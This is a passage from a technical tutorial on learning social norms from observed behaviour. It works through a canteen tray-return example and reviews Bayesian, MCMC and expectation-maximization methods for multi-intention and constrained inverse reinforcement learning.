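False norms are a greater risk when the list is long. In the ten-route canteen, diners who have never heard of the norm still take a respectful route 60% of the time, so there is an 8% chance that five in a row will do so. On a list of 2,400 unrelated false norms that each rule out four routes in ten, about 190 would have no violations after five episodes, and each would have its odds multiplied by ten. After 20 episodes, the expected number with no violations is below one.

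Cranefield and colleagues gave every norm starting odds of 0.5 and regarded the exact value as unimportant, because their learner only ranks the candidates and follows the top few. The value does matter for a learner that has to decide whether a norm exists at all. If we expect a canteen to have about three norms and the list has 68 candidates, each should start with a probability of around 5%. Candidates that mean almost the same thing should split one starting probability between them, because otherwise a norm becomes more probable just by being listed in several wordings.

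The list may also have to specify who each norm applies to. Suppose half the diners are students, and the newcomer sees four people told off for leaving their trays, all of them students. If the norm applies to everyone and students leave trays as often as others, the probability that all four would be students is 1/16. If the norm applies only to students, the probability is 1. The evidence favours the narrower norm by 16 to 1, but a newcomer who initially thought the general norm 16 times as likely would now consider the two equally likely.

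In the experiment in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw examples of people from unfamiliar groups violating an unfamiliar rule. Their conclusions about whom the rule applied to depended on both the statistical evidence and what they already knew about the relevant social categories. The paper's computational analysis suggests that how strongly people expect norms to apply broadly also matters.

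### Estimating the type shares at the same time

The calculations above take the compliance rate as given, but a learner that doesn't know the norm is unlikely to know how many people follow it. The learner can instead put a prior on the rate and update its beliefs about the norm and the rate together.

Suppose the newcomer to the canteen considers compliance rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 equally likely, then sees eight routes that respect the norm and two that violate it.

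| Compliance rate | Factor for a respectful route | Factor for a violation | Factor for all ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.36 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.11 |

The learner multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.63, the average of the last column. A learner that had fixed the compliance rate at 0.9 would have lowered the odds. To update its probabilities for the compliance rate, the learner divides each number in the last column by the column's total. If the norm exists, the probability is 9% for a rate of 0.9, 48% for 0.6 and 43% for 0.3.

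The prior shouldn't allow compliance rates too close to zero. A norm that 5% of diners follow predicts almost the same behaviour as no norm. Even if 100 diners split 60 to 40 between the two kinds of route, the average split without a norm, the odds of such a norm would fall by only 8%. A learner whose prior includes such norms can hardly ever rule one out. The modeller therefore has to decide what share of people must follow a norm for it to count as the group's norm, which the working definition at the start left open.

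For three types, the prior covers every combination of shares that adds up to one. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which acts like the imaginary diners described earlier. If the learner knows how each type behaves under each norm, it can then proceed as follows:

1. List the combinations of shares in steps of five percentage points. There are 231 of them.
2. Pair each combination with each candidate norm. With 68 norms, this gives 15,708 pairs.
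3. For each pair, calculate the probability of every diner's record with the formula for permanent types, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Multiply the result by the prior probabilities of the norm and the shares, then rescale so that the 15,708 numbers sum to one. This treats the 68 norms as exclusive alternatives, one of which can be "no norm".
5. To get the probability of a norm, add up all the pairs that contain it. To get the probability of a combination of shares, add up all the pairs that contain that combination.

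A computer can do this update almost instantly. The update also shows how much conclusions about the norm depend on conclusions about the people. The same data may fit both a strict norm that few diners follow and a lenient one that most do, and the learner keeps a probability for each instead of committing to one.

### When the list is too long

Checking every combination of norms soon becomes impractical, because 68 candidates form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets if several norms can hold at once. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* avoids this by updating each norm as if it were the only one, but therefore accepts overlapping norms. Unknown return rates, temperatures and values of w also produce too many combinations to check. Ten unknown numbers with 20 possible values each have about 10¹³.

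The list of candidate norms can be endless, because a norm may contain conditions within conditions, such as "if you have moved a green square after moving a red circle, put the next blue block in zone 3". *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) handles such norms with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of smaller parts. Each rule has a probability, and together these probabilities give every norm a prior. Longer norms usually get lower priors because they need more rules, so adding an exception that changes nothing makes a norm less probable.

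The learner then explores the possible norms by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that samples from a probability distribution instead of calculating all of it:

1. Generate a norm at random from the grammar.
2. Pick a part of it at random and replace it with a newly generated part of the same kind.
3. Compare the new norm with the old one, taking into account their priors, how well they explain the data, and how likely the sampler was to propose a move in either direction.
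4. If the new norm comes out ahead, adopt it. If it comes out a third as good, adopt it with probability one third, and otherwise keep the old one.
5. Repeat many times and discard the early part of the run. The share of the remaining steps spent on each norm approximates its posterior probability.

In the test, a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks between three zones while mostly obeying a hidden norm, and the method identified the norm correctly. The observer knew in advance how often the robot ignored the norm. Since even a long run may stay stuck near its starting norm, the paper recommends starting several runs from very different norms and checking that their results are similar.

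The learner can also sample the types. Given a norm and the type shares, it draws a type for each diner according to that type's probability. For example, it labels the diner who returned one tray out of two as compliant about half the time. The learner then counts the diners of each type, adds the imaginary diners from the prior, and draws new shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution. Finally, it draws a norm in proportion to how well each candidate explains the diners' behaviour given their types, and repeats the process.

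Such a sampler can get stuck on one norm, because the types it draws depend on its current norm. If that norm is "leave your tray on the table", it will class the diners who leave their trays as compliant and those who walk to the rack as selfish or careless. Given those types, the opposite norm fits the data badly, so the sampler rarely switches to it. It switches more easily if it compares norms by summing over each diner's possible types, as in the formula for permanent types, and draws the types only afterwards.

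## Estimating norm and types together by expectation-maximization

A norm can also consist of numbers with too many possible values to list. In the canteen's choice rule, the penalty w that a diner attaches to leaving her tray could be 3, 3.1 or anything in between. A newcomer who also wants to learn about queue-jumping and spilled coffee must estimate a penalty for each. Expectation-maximization (EM) searches for the single set of numbers that fits best, instead of keeping a probability for every candidate set.

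The newcomer's problem is circular. If they knew which diners were compliant, they could estimate the norm from those diners' behaviour, and if they knew the norm, they could work out who was compliant. EM starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

1. The expectation step (E step) calculates each diner's *responsibilities*, the probabilities that she belongs to each type given her record and the current estimates.
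2. The maximization step (M step) re-estimates the type shares and each type's behaviour, counting each diner towards a type in proportion to her responsibility.

The E step is Bayes' rule with the current shares as the prior:

responsibility of a type = share × P(record | type) / sum over types of [share × P(record | type)]

In the M step, a type's new share is its average responsibility across diners. If the only unknown about a type's behaviour is its return rate, the new rate is the number of trays returned divided by the number of meals eaten, with each diner's counts weighted by her responsibility for that type.

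### One iteration with ten diners

Suppose the newcomer watches ten diners at five meals each, all far from the rack. The diners return 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0 trays. That is 32 out of 50, a pooled rate of 0.64. The newcomer fits two groups, starting from equal shares and return rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

For a diner who returned four trays out of five, the probability of her record is 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.0720 in the first group and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0057 in the second. The groups' shares are equal and cancel out, so the first group's responsibility for her is 0.0720 / (0.0720 + 0.0057) = 0.93. The third column below gives the results of the same calculation for the other diners.

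| Trays returned | Number of diners | First group's responsibility, iteration 1 | First group's responsibility, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.986 | over 0.999 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.927 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.073 | under 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.014 | under 0.001 |

The responsibilities in the third column add up to 6.26 diners, so the first group's share rises from 0.5 to 0.63. Those 6.26 diners ate 31.3 meals and returned 27.9 trays, a return rate of 0.89. The second group gets the remaining 18.7 meals and 4.1 trays, a rate of 0.22. The newcomer then repeats both steps with the new share and rates.

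| | First group's share | First group's return rate | Second group's return rate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.300 | −29.12 |
| After 1 iteration | 0.626 | 0.891 | 0.220 | −24.33 |
| After 2 iterations | 0.604 | 0.927 | 0.202 | −24.04 |
| After 3 iterations | 0.599 | 0.932 | 0.204 | −24.03 |
| At convergence | 0.598 | 0.932 | 0.205 | −24.03 |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of all ten records under the model. A model in which everybody returns 64% of their trays has a log-likelihood of −32.67, so the records are more than 5,000 times as probable under the two-group model as under this one.

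The second group's return rate is about twice the 10% rate of selfish diners in the canteen example. One diner returned two of the group's four trays, and the other three diners returned only 2 trays in 15 meals. She may be careless rather than selfish, but a model with two groups has no separate group for careless diners.

### Why the likelihood never falls

The log-likelihood is a sum over diners of

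log(sum over types of [share × P(record | type)]).

The sum inside the logarithm makes this awkward to maximize directly, because every type's parameters affect every diner's term. EM replaces it with a simpler quantity that is never larger. Take any positive numbers r, one per type, that add up to one for each diner. The log of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logs, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so each diner's term is at least

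sum over types of r × log[share × P(record | type) / r].

This is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. It equals the log-likelihood when the ratio inside the brackets is the same for every type, which happens exactly when the r's are the responsibilities. The E step sets the r's to the responsibilities at the current estimates, which raises the bound to equal the log-likelihood there. The M step holds the r's fixed and chooses the shares and parameters that maximize the bound. The log-likelihood at the new estimates is at least as high as this maximized bound, which is at least as high as the old log-likelihood, so an iteration of EM never lowers the log-likelihood.

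In the M step, the logarithm now applies to each type separately, so the modeller can fit the types one at a time, treating the weighted diners as ordinary data. The argument also holds if the M step only raises the bound instead of maximizing it, which helps when a full maximization would take hours.

The guarantee covers only the fit to the data. An iteration can raise the likelihood while moving the estimated norm further from the true one, and the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

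### Groups with different rewards

For a return rate, the M step is a division. When the unknowns are penalties or reward weights and the demonstrators act over many steps, it becomes a problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, worked out this combination for rewards in general. One of their examples is a driver who goes to the shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Each group of trajectories has its own reward function, a weighted sum of features such as speed and the number of collisions. The algorithm is as follows:

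1. Choose the number of groups, and start with random shares and random reward weights.
2. For each group, calculate how valuable each action is in each state, including the later rewards it leads to. Convert these values into probabilities with a choice rule like the canteen's.
3. In the E step, multiply the probabilities of all the actions in a trajectory, then multiply by the group's share. Rescale the results so that each trajectory's responsibilities sum to one.
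4. In the M step, set each share to the average responsibility. Then change each group's reward weights in small steps that make the trajectories more probable, with each trajectory weighted by its responsibility.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of iterations.

Step 4 is ordinary IRL on weighted data, so a modeller can use other IRL methods there. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven methods, and the two that maximize a likelihood worked best.

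They first tested the clustering on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert always avoided the puddles and supplied five trajectories, and the other ignored them and supplied seven. The algorithm was given five groups and found two distinct behaviours, which the other three groups duplicated. One of the second expert's trajectories could have come from either expert, and after one iteration the algorithm gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider.

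The copies did no harm on the grid. But in a canteen where 60% of diners are compliant, the copies could split those diners into three groups of 20% each, and a newcomer looking for the largest group might then pick the selfish one.

The second test used a simulated motorway. One person drove in four styles: avoiding both collisions and the verge, avoiding only collisions, hitting every car but staying on the road, and hitting every car without minding the verge. The algorithm sorted the recordings into six groups. Given a new stretch of driving in the second style, the learner calculated the probability of each group, averaged the groups' reward functions weighted by these probabilities, and acted on the result. It did better than both a learner that pooled all the recordings as if they were in one style and a learner that used only the new stretch. Because one person acted out all four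 styles, they were probably easier to separate than the habits of four real drivers would be.

Averaging the rewards doesn't suit a learner of norms, though it makes sense for a learner that wants to drive like a particular person. A newcomer who watched a diner with a 50% chance of being selfish would learn half the penalty for leaving a tray, and one who watched a certainly selfish diner would learn to leave every tray behind.

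### Tying the groups to one norm

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' groups have nothing in common except their environment. For norm learning, the modeller can instead assume that there is one norm and that groups differ only in how much they care about it. The value of an action to a member of a group is then

own benefit − w × (n₁ × violation₁ + n₂ × violation₂ + …).

The n's measure how serious each kind of violation is and are the same for everyone, while each group has its own w. Setting w to 0 for the selfish group and 1 for the compliant group fixes the scale. With six kinds of violation and three groups, separate rewards would need 18 penalties, whereas the tied model needs only six n's and the careless group's w.

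The M step now has two parts. The modeller first holds the w's fixed and adjusts the n's and the own-benefit terms, using all the diners, then holds those fixed and adjusts the remaining w. Both changes raise the same lower bound, so the likelihood still never falls. In the first part, a diner's influence on the n's is proportional to her responsibility for a group times that group's w. A diner who is almost certainly selfish barely affects the estimated norm, but her choices still help the modeller estimate how much people dislike the walk.

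For the ten diners, with a temperature of 1 and no trembles, the log-odds of returning a tray are again the value of returning it minus the value of leaving it. The second group's log-odds are ln(0.205 / 0.795) = −1.36. If that group gives the norm no weight, the walk must lower the value of returning a tray by 1.36. The first group's log-odds are ln(0.932 / 0.068) = 2.62, so the norm must raise that value by 2.62 + 1.36 = 3.98 for its members. A third group that gave the norm half as much weight as the first would have log-odds of −1.36 + 1.99 = 0.63 and would return 65% of its trays.

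The opposite norm, leaving trays on the table, fits exactly as well if the first group enjoys the walk and values it at 2.62. The modeller can rule this out only by adding the assumption that people don't enjoy carrying trays across a room.

The tie can also be wrong. A diner who never jumps the queue but never returns her tray can't be described by a single w, because she takes one violation seriously and the other not at all. If many diners are like this, the tied model will fit much worse than the one with separate penalties, so the modeller can check the tie by comparing the two fits.

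*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ties the groups' rewards together more loosely. Its reward function is a neural network in two parts. All groups share the first part, which turns a description of the situation into features. Each group has its own second part, which turns those features into a reward. Rare groups can therefore benefit from what the network learns from common ones. But two groups can still value the same feature in opposite ways, so the shared part needn't contain a norm.

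Some work on learning constraints assumes that demonstrators obey the same constraint even if they want different things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, by Lindner and colleagues, which doesn't require knowing the demonstrators' rewards. It treats a behaviour as safe only if its average features are a blend of those demonstrated. If one group in a canteen returns 93% of its trays and another returns 20%, any return rate between the two would count as safe. A robot that returned every tray would fall outside that range, so the method would class its behaviour as unsafe. A related method by Kim and colleagues assumes known rewards and a limited set of possible constraints, which helps it generalize to new tasks.

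### Starting values and restarts

EM improves on a starting guess, so its result depends on that guess. If the newcomer starts with two equal groups that both return 50% of their trays, every responsibility is 0.5. The M step then sets both rates to 0.64, the responsibilities stay at 0.5, and nothing changes after that. The log-likelihood remains at −32.67, far below the −24.03 that two groups can reach. Even a small difference between the starting rates, such as 0.51 and 0.49, is enough to avoid this. Swapping the starting rates produces the same final groups in the opposite order.

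With more groups and more parameters, different starts often lead to different solutions, so modellers usually try many random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. LiMIIRL, the method of Snoswell and colleagues, instead looks for one good start:

1. Summarize each trajectory by its features, such as how much of it the demonstrator spent on each kind of ground.
2. Sort the trajectories into groups with similar features, using a standard clustering method.
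3. Set the starting shares to the sizes of these groups.
4. Set each group's starting reward weights either to the group's average features or to the weights that best explain its trajectories.
5. Run EM from there.

For the ten diners, this would put the six who returned four or five trays in one group and the remaining four in the other. The starting shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting rates would be 28/30 = 0.933 and 4/20 = 0.2, already within 0.005 of the final estimates.

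Snoswell and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly generated grids. Agents crossed each grid through lanes of three kinds of terrain, such as water, dirt and grass, and each agent strongly preferred one of the three. The table gives averages, and lower values are better in every column. The grouping error is zero if the algorithm sorts the demonstrations perfectly, and the reward error is the value lost by acting on the learned rewards instead of the true ones.

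| Starting point | Iterations | Seconds | Grouping error | Reward error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, best-fitting weights | 3.4 | 33 | 0.03 | 3.70 | 19.65 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 22 | 0.04 | 4.49 | 19.76 |
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 0.13 | 6.75 | 20.05 |
| True labels supplied | – | – | 0.04 | 3.65 | 19.65 |

Clustering first did about as well as knowing the true groups. The random starts had a grouping error three to four times as high and a much larger reward error, yet their likelihoods were nearly the same. A modeller who compares restarts by likelihood alone could therefore choose a solution with the wrong rewards. Comparing the estimated penalties as well is safer. If the best few runs fit almost equally well but differ on whether leaving a tray is a violation, the newcomer hasn't learned the norm.

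Snoswell and colleagues also prove that their starting point is close to optimal if the groups' typical trajectories are far enough apart in their features. Here, "close to optimal" means only that another iteration of EM would barely change the responsibilities, which would also be true at a poor local solution.

The method also works only if people with similar features have similar motives. If the newcomer saw some diners only at the rack by the exit, clustering on return rates would group the selfish ones among them with the compliant diners. Using a separate return rate for each rack would avoid this, but only for diners the newcomer has seen at both racks.

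On real data, the advantage was smaller. Snoswell and colleagues fitted three groups to taxi trips in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments. They stopped each M step early, after 50 evaluations, which is allowed as long as the bound goes up. Starting from clusters with best-fitting weights took an average of 1.2 iterations, versus 3.3 from random starts, and saved about 130 minutes. Starting from average features took 4.2 iterations, more than a random start, which they attribute to overlap between the groups. All three starts ended with similar likelihoods. Nobody knows the drivers' true intentions, so we can't tell from this experiment which rewards were right.

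### Different constraints for different groups

Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (2023), studied groups that obey different constraints, such as lorries and cars that keep different distances from the vehicle in front. The demonstrators' reward is known. For each group, a neural network estimates the *permissibility* of each action in each situation, meaning the probability that it is allowed. The method goes through a loop that resembles EM:

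1. For each group, generate trajectories with the current imitation policy, the learner's model of how that group behaves.
2. Use these trajectories to train a density estimator, a neural network that calculates how common each combination of situation and action is in each group.
3. Add up the log-densities along each demonstrated trajectory, and assign the whole trajectory to the group with the highest total.
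4. For each group, raise the permissibility of what its demonstrators did, and lower that of what the imitation policy did.
5. Improve each imitation policy under the new constraint, and repeat until the policies reproduce the demonstrations.

Qiao and colleagues judge whole trajectories because a lorry and a car can behave identically for long stretches. They also rely on a theorem that two different policies can't produce every pair of situation and action equally often, so with enough data one can tell the groups apart by the densities of these pairs.

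In step 5, the policy for a group maximizes

expected reward + α₁ × log P(group | trajectory) − (α₂ − α₁) × entropy,

subject to a minimum level of permissibility. Entropy measures how unpredictable the group's behaviour is, and the α's set the balance between the terms. The second term rewards behaviour that is recognizable as that group's. Early in training, when the density estimates are still poor, this term can swamp the reward. Qiao and colleagues therefore replace it with a score for how much the policy's behaviour resembles typical moments from its own group compared with those from other groups.

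The experiment used simulated robots of two types. One type moved forwards and the other backwards, and each had its own forbidden zone. The table compares the method with an earlier one that learns a single constraint for all demonstrators. Each cell shows how often the learned policies for the two types violated the true constraints.

| Robot | Single constraint | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|
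| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

Separate constraints helped with every robot, though the swimmer and the walker still broke theirs often. These figures come from only three training runs per method and vary widely between runs. Without the resemblance score, the half-cheetah's violation rates rose from zero to 33% and 34%. In another test, Qiao and colleagues deliberately assigned 20% of the demonstrations to the wrong group in the first round, and the method recovered. They also tested the method on recordings of cars on German motorways, in which one group kept at least 20 metres from the car in front and the other at least 40. The learned policies mostly kept these distances, but Qiao and colleagues call this result preliminary.

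### The cost of assigning people outright

Step 3 puts each trajectory entirely in one group, whereas EM would divide it according to the responsibilities. The method also assigns trajectories as if all groups were equally common, so it doesn't use the type shares. Both shortcuts are harmless when trajectories are long enough to leave no doubt about which group they belong to, but they distort the result when trajectories are short.

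Suppose half of all diners return 70% of their trays and the other half return 50%, and the newcomer sees five meals from each of a very large number of people. Even if the newcomer starts from the true rates, outright assignment puts everyone with four or five returned trays in the first group and everyone else in the second. The first group then appears to contain 36% of diners and return 86% of its trays, while the second appears to return 46%. Repeating the procedure doesn't correct this, because the new rates lead to the same assignments. The newcomer would conclude that compliant diners are rarer and stricter than they are. Dividing each diner between the groups by responsibility would leave the true rates unchanged.

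As a compromise, one of the two algorithms in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws a group for each trajectory at random, in proportion to the responsibilities, and treats the draw as certain until the next round. Each trajectory still has one group, but borderline diners are split between the groups, so the difference between the groups' rates isn't exaggerated. The estimates keep fluctuating from round to round, which matters more in small samples.

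### Records with many measurements

A robot that follows people around records dozens of measurements at every moment, and most combinations of them occur only once. It may also have no simulator for testing a policy. The doctoral dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) deals with such data. Its method, EM-EDM, keeps the E step of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues but replaces the IRL in the M step with a neural network for each group.

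The network gives every action a score in every situation. The scores in a situation determine how likely the group is to take each action there and, taken together, how likely its members are to be in that situation. Training fits both likelihoods to the records, so the network learns from the situations people end up in as well as from what they do there, without having to try out any actions.

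Islam applied the method to students using a tutoring program on probability. Before each problem, a student chose whether to solve it alone, solve it together with the program, or read a worked solution. The records had 142 continuous measurements, such as the time per step and the number of hints requested. From 53 students' records, the method predicted 79.5% of the choices correctly, compared with 73.7% for the same kind of network without groups. When it learned from 24 students in one year and predicted the choices of 29 students in the next, the figures were 74.5% and 66.9%. Islam also sorted the later students into the groups found the year before. If that sorting used the later students' own choices, part of the gain may come from using the same choices the method was meant to predict.

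The 53 students fell into groups of 25, 13, 11 and 4. A group of four gives a neural network very little to learn from. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much the students learned. On the largest of three sets of hospital records on the treatment of septic shock, EM-EDM beat the single network on all four measures. On the other two sets, each method won on two measures.

EM-EDM, like most apprenticeship methods, assumes that the demonstrators are good at what they do. Islam met this condition by keeping only the students whose test results had improved enough or stayed high, which excluded 75 of the original 128. A newcomer to a canteen can't select people this way, because any test of who behaves well would already assume the norm.

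### Which methods leave room for violators

Qiao and colleagues assume that every group obeys some constraint and that the demonstrations contain no violations. Lindner's and Kim's methods also assume that every group obeys a constraint, but it is the same one for everybody. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, Snoswell and colleagues, Islam, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* give each group its own reward or policy, so their methods don't require any group to obey a constraint and can fit a selfish group as easily as a compliant one.

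A selfish group could still fit into Qiao and colleagues' scheme as a group whose constraint forbids nothing. If walking to the rack takes effort and there is no rule, a reward-maximizer would leave the tray. A compliant diner who forgets one tray in ten fits less well. Unless the modeller adds trembles, her lapses would count as evidence that leaving a tray is allowed.

Careless diners don't fit at all, because neither the known reward nor a constraint explains why someone returns half her trays at both racks.

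## Telling careless people from selfish ones

When the tray rack is far from the tables, selfish and careless diners both leave their trays behind, so a learner that watches only these meals easily confuses them. Careless diners may accept the norm but fail to act on it, so a learner that counts them as selfish will underestimate how many people accept it.

### A tray left by the exit

So far, the careless diners in the canteen, who are a tenth of all diners, have returned half their trays. Suppose instead that they forget more often and return only 20%, wherever the rack is. The other types behave as before. The newcomer watches one diner leave her tray behind at three meals when the rack is far away, then at two meals when it is by the exit.

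| What the newcomer has seen | Compliant | Selfish | Forgetful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Three trays left, rack far away | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| A fourth tray left, rack by the exit | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| A fifth tray left, rack by the exit | under 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

After three meals, the prior times the likelihood is 0.3 × 0.9³ = 0.219 for "selfish", 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.051 for "forgetful" and 0.0006 for "compliant". The probability that she is selfish is 0.219 divided by the total, or 0.81. Each tray left by the exit then multiplies the odds that she is forgetful rather than selfish by 0.8/0.1 = 8, because a selfish diner has no reason to leave her tray there.

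Two more abandoned trays at the far rack would have raised the probability that the diner is selfish only from 0.81 to 0.84. Starting from even odds, the newcomer would need to watch a forgetful diner for about 100 meals at the far rack to reach odds of 99 to 1 against her being selfish, but only three or four meals by the exit.

To find careless people, the newcomer should look for situations in which self-interest and the norm favour the same action. Someone who still fails to take it is probably not being selfish. The newcomer still needs meals where following the norm goes against self-interest to separate compliant diners from selfish ones. Behaviour unrelated to the norm can also help identify careless people. If a diner keeps leaving her own umbrella under the table, she probably leaves her tray out of carelessness too.

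### One temperature for everybody

Many mixture models in IRL give all demonstrators the same temperature, so they can represent erratic behaviour only as weak preferences. The table shows return rates for compliant diners (w = 3) and selfish ones at two temperatures, without trembles.

| Type | Temperature | Rack far away | Rack by the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 88% | 98% |
| Compliant | 4 | 62% | 73% |
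| Selfish | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Selfish | 4 | 44% | 56% |

A model that fixes everyone's temperature at 1 can reproduce the second row only by dividing all of that diner's values by four. In that model, she minds both breaking the norm and the walk a quarter as much as other compliant diners do. She and the erratic selfish diner each need a separate reward group. The model then has four groups and does not represent the fact that two of them take the norm equally seriously.

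The result is worse if the modeller allows only two groups. If those groups have the return rates in the first and third rows, the erratic compliant diner's record will typically favour the selfish group by about 100 to 1 after ten meals at each rack.

### Rewards crossed with temperatures

TRAIL-IRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, gives each trajectory a reward class and a temperature class. With K rewards and H temperatures there are K × H combinations, each with its own share of the population. Both compliant and selfish people can therefore be careless, so carelessness is not treated as a third type. The method deals with rewards in general, not with norms.

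The data can't determine both the size of the rewards and the temperature, so Zhu and colleagues fix the size of every reward function. They require the rewards of the available actions to average zero in each situation, and all the rewards together to have a root mean square of one. Lowering the reward for entering a situation and raising the reward for leaving it by the same amount, adjusted for the delay, changes the reward function but not the choices. The zero-average condition removes this second ambiguity.

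For a compliant diner, returning the tray scores −1 at the far rack and leaving it scores −3. By the exit, the scores are +1 and −3. The modeller centres each pair on zero, which gives +1 and −1 at the far rack and +2 and −2 by the exit. The modeller then divides these four scores and the temperatures by the scores' root mean square, 1.58, so the temperatures of 1 and 4 become 0.63 and 2.5.

The selfish diner's centred rewards are only 0.5 in size, so the same division turns her temperatures of 1 and 4 into 2 and 8. She now appears about three times as erratic as a compliant diner with the same original temperature. Normalizing this way assumes that everybody cares equally strongly overall, so weaker preferences look like randomness. The canteen now has four temperatures instead of two, and each occurs with only one of the rewards.

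For norms, a modeller could instead fix the scale by assuming that everyone dislikes the walk equally. Moving the rack from the exit to the far end then lowers the log-odds of returning a tray by 2 divided by the temperature, for compliant and selfish diners alike. The model therefore assigns a higher temperature to diners whom the distance affects less. This assumption also has a drawback, because a diner who doesn't mind walking will look careless.

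### How long the records must be

Under their normalization, Zhu and colleagues prove that the probabilities of all trajectories of length

2KH|S| − 1

determine the rewards, the temperatures, the shares and the numbers of classes, where |S| is the number of states. The theorem assumes that the modeller knows how actions lead from state to state, that every state is reachable from every other, and that every combination of reward and temperature has a positive share.

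The proof first assumes infinitely long trajectories. The frequency of each action in each state then reveals the demonstrator's policy, and the normalization ensures that only one pair of reward and temperature produces that policy. Demonstrators can therefore be grouped into reward classes by their rewards and temperature classes by their temperatures. A further argument shows that trajectories of the finite length given above are enough.

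Suppose the modeller represents a canteen as five places, including the street outside so that diners can come back. With two rewards and two temperatures, the theorem's sufficient length is 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 − 1 = 39 steps, or about ten visits of four steps each. Shorter records may also be enough, because this length is not necessarily the minimum. Like other identifiability results, the theorem assumes unlimited data.

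### Fitting the crossed model

The fitting algorithm is a version of EM that treats every combination as a separate type but shares the estimates between them:

1. Pool all the trajectories and find the reward and temperature that best reproduce the average behaviour.
2. Choose several sets of starting values, with rewards spread around this average reward and temperatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Start with equal shares.
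3. Update the responsibilities and shares as in ordinary EM, for all K × H combinations.
4. Adjust each reward to make its trajectories more probable, using the evidence from every temperature class, and rescale it to size one. Keep the change only if the fit doesn't get worse.
5. Try a range of values for each temperature, using the evidence from every reward class, and again keep only changes that don't worsen the fit.
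6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the estimates settle, and keep the best result from all the starts.

The sharing in steps 4 and 5 lets the model learn more from limited data. An erratic compliant diner helps it estimate what compliant people want, and an erratic selfish diner helps it estimate how randomly the erratic people choose.

Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated travellers in a grid of 80 squares. Each traveller headed for one of two opposite corners with a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5, and the four combinations were equally common. In the table, a classification score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The reward error is calculated with each reward function scaled to size one.

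| Actions per trajectory | Classification, 50 trajectories | Classification, 300 trajectories | Reward error, 50 trajectories | Reward error, 300 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.283 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.040 | 0.017 |

Watching more travellers improved the reward estimates but hardly helped to classify each traveller, because the individual records were still just as short. By the theorem, a record of 639 actions is sufficient here, but the classification score was already 0.87 or higher with 500.

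Learning the norm may not require classifying everyone. When the simulation had four temperatures instead of two, the classification score for 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions fell to 0.46, but the reward error stayed at about 0.02. The algorithm often confused neighbouring levels of randomness but still estimated the travellers' rewards accurately.

The results were less reliable with three destinations. With 300 trajectories, the average reward error rose from 0.07 at 100 actions per trajectory to 0.18 at 2,000. More data should not make the estimates worse, so the algorithm was probably settling on poor solutions in some runs.

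### Extra reward groups as a substitute

Zhu and colleagues also compared their crossed model with a mixture that had the same number of groups, each with its own reward, but one temperature shared by all groups. When the travellers differed in both destination and temperature, with two of each, the classification score was 0.97 for the crossed model and 0.50 for the reward-only mixture. Sorting everyone perfectly by destination and ignoring temperature would also score 0.50, so the mixture probably did this. The mixture's reward error was 0.71, compared with 0.017 for the crossed model, and much of the mixture's error may have come from its two spare groups.

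The crossed model predicted new behaviour only slightly better. Its log-likelihood was higher by about 0.002 per action, which makes a trajectory of 1,000 actions about nine times as probable under it. Someone who compared the models only on next-action prediction could easily miss that one of them had the wrong rewards.

The comparison puts reward-only mixtures at a greater disadvantage than most applications would. Zhu and colleagues normalized the rewards in both models, so the reward-only mixture couldn't give erratic travellers a weaker version of the same reward. They prove that it can't reproduce the crossed model's behaviour under this restriction. Without the restriction, a reward-only mixture with one group per combination reproduces that behaviour exactly, as in the canteen. The crossed model would still need fewer parameters and would still show which groups share a reward.

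A score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters selected both numbers of classes correctly in 90–100% of 50 runs, depending on the simulation. Every mistake was one class too many. The simulated data came from models of exactly the assumed form, with 1,000 actions per trajectory, and data from real people will be less well suited to the method.

### White storks

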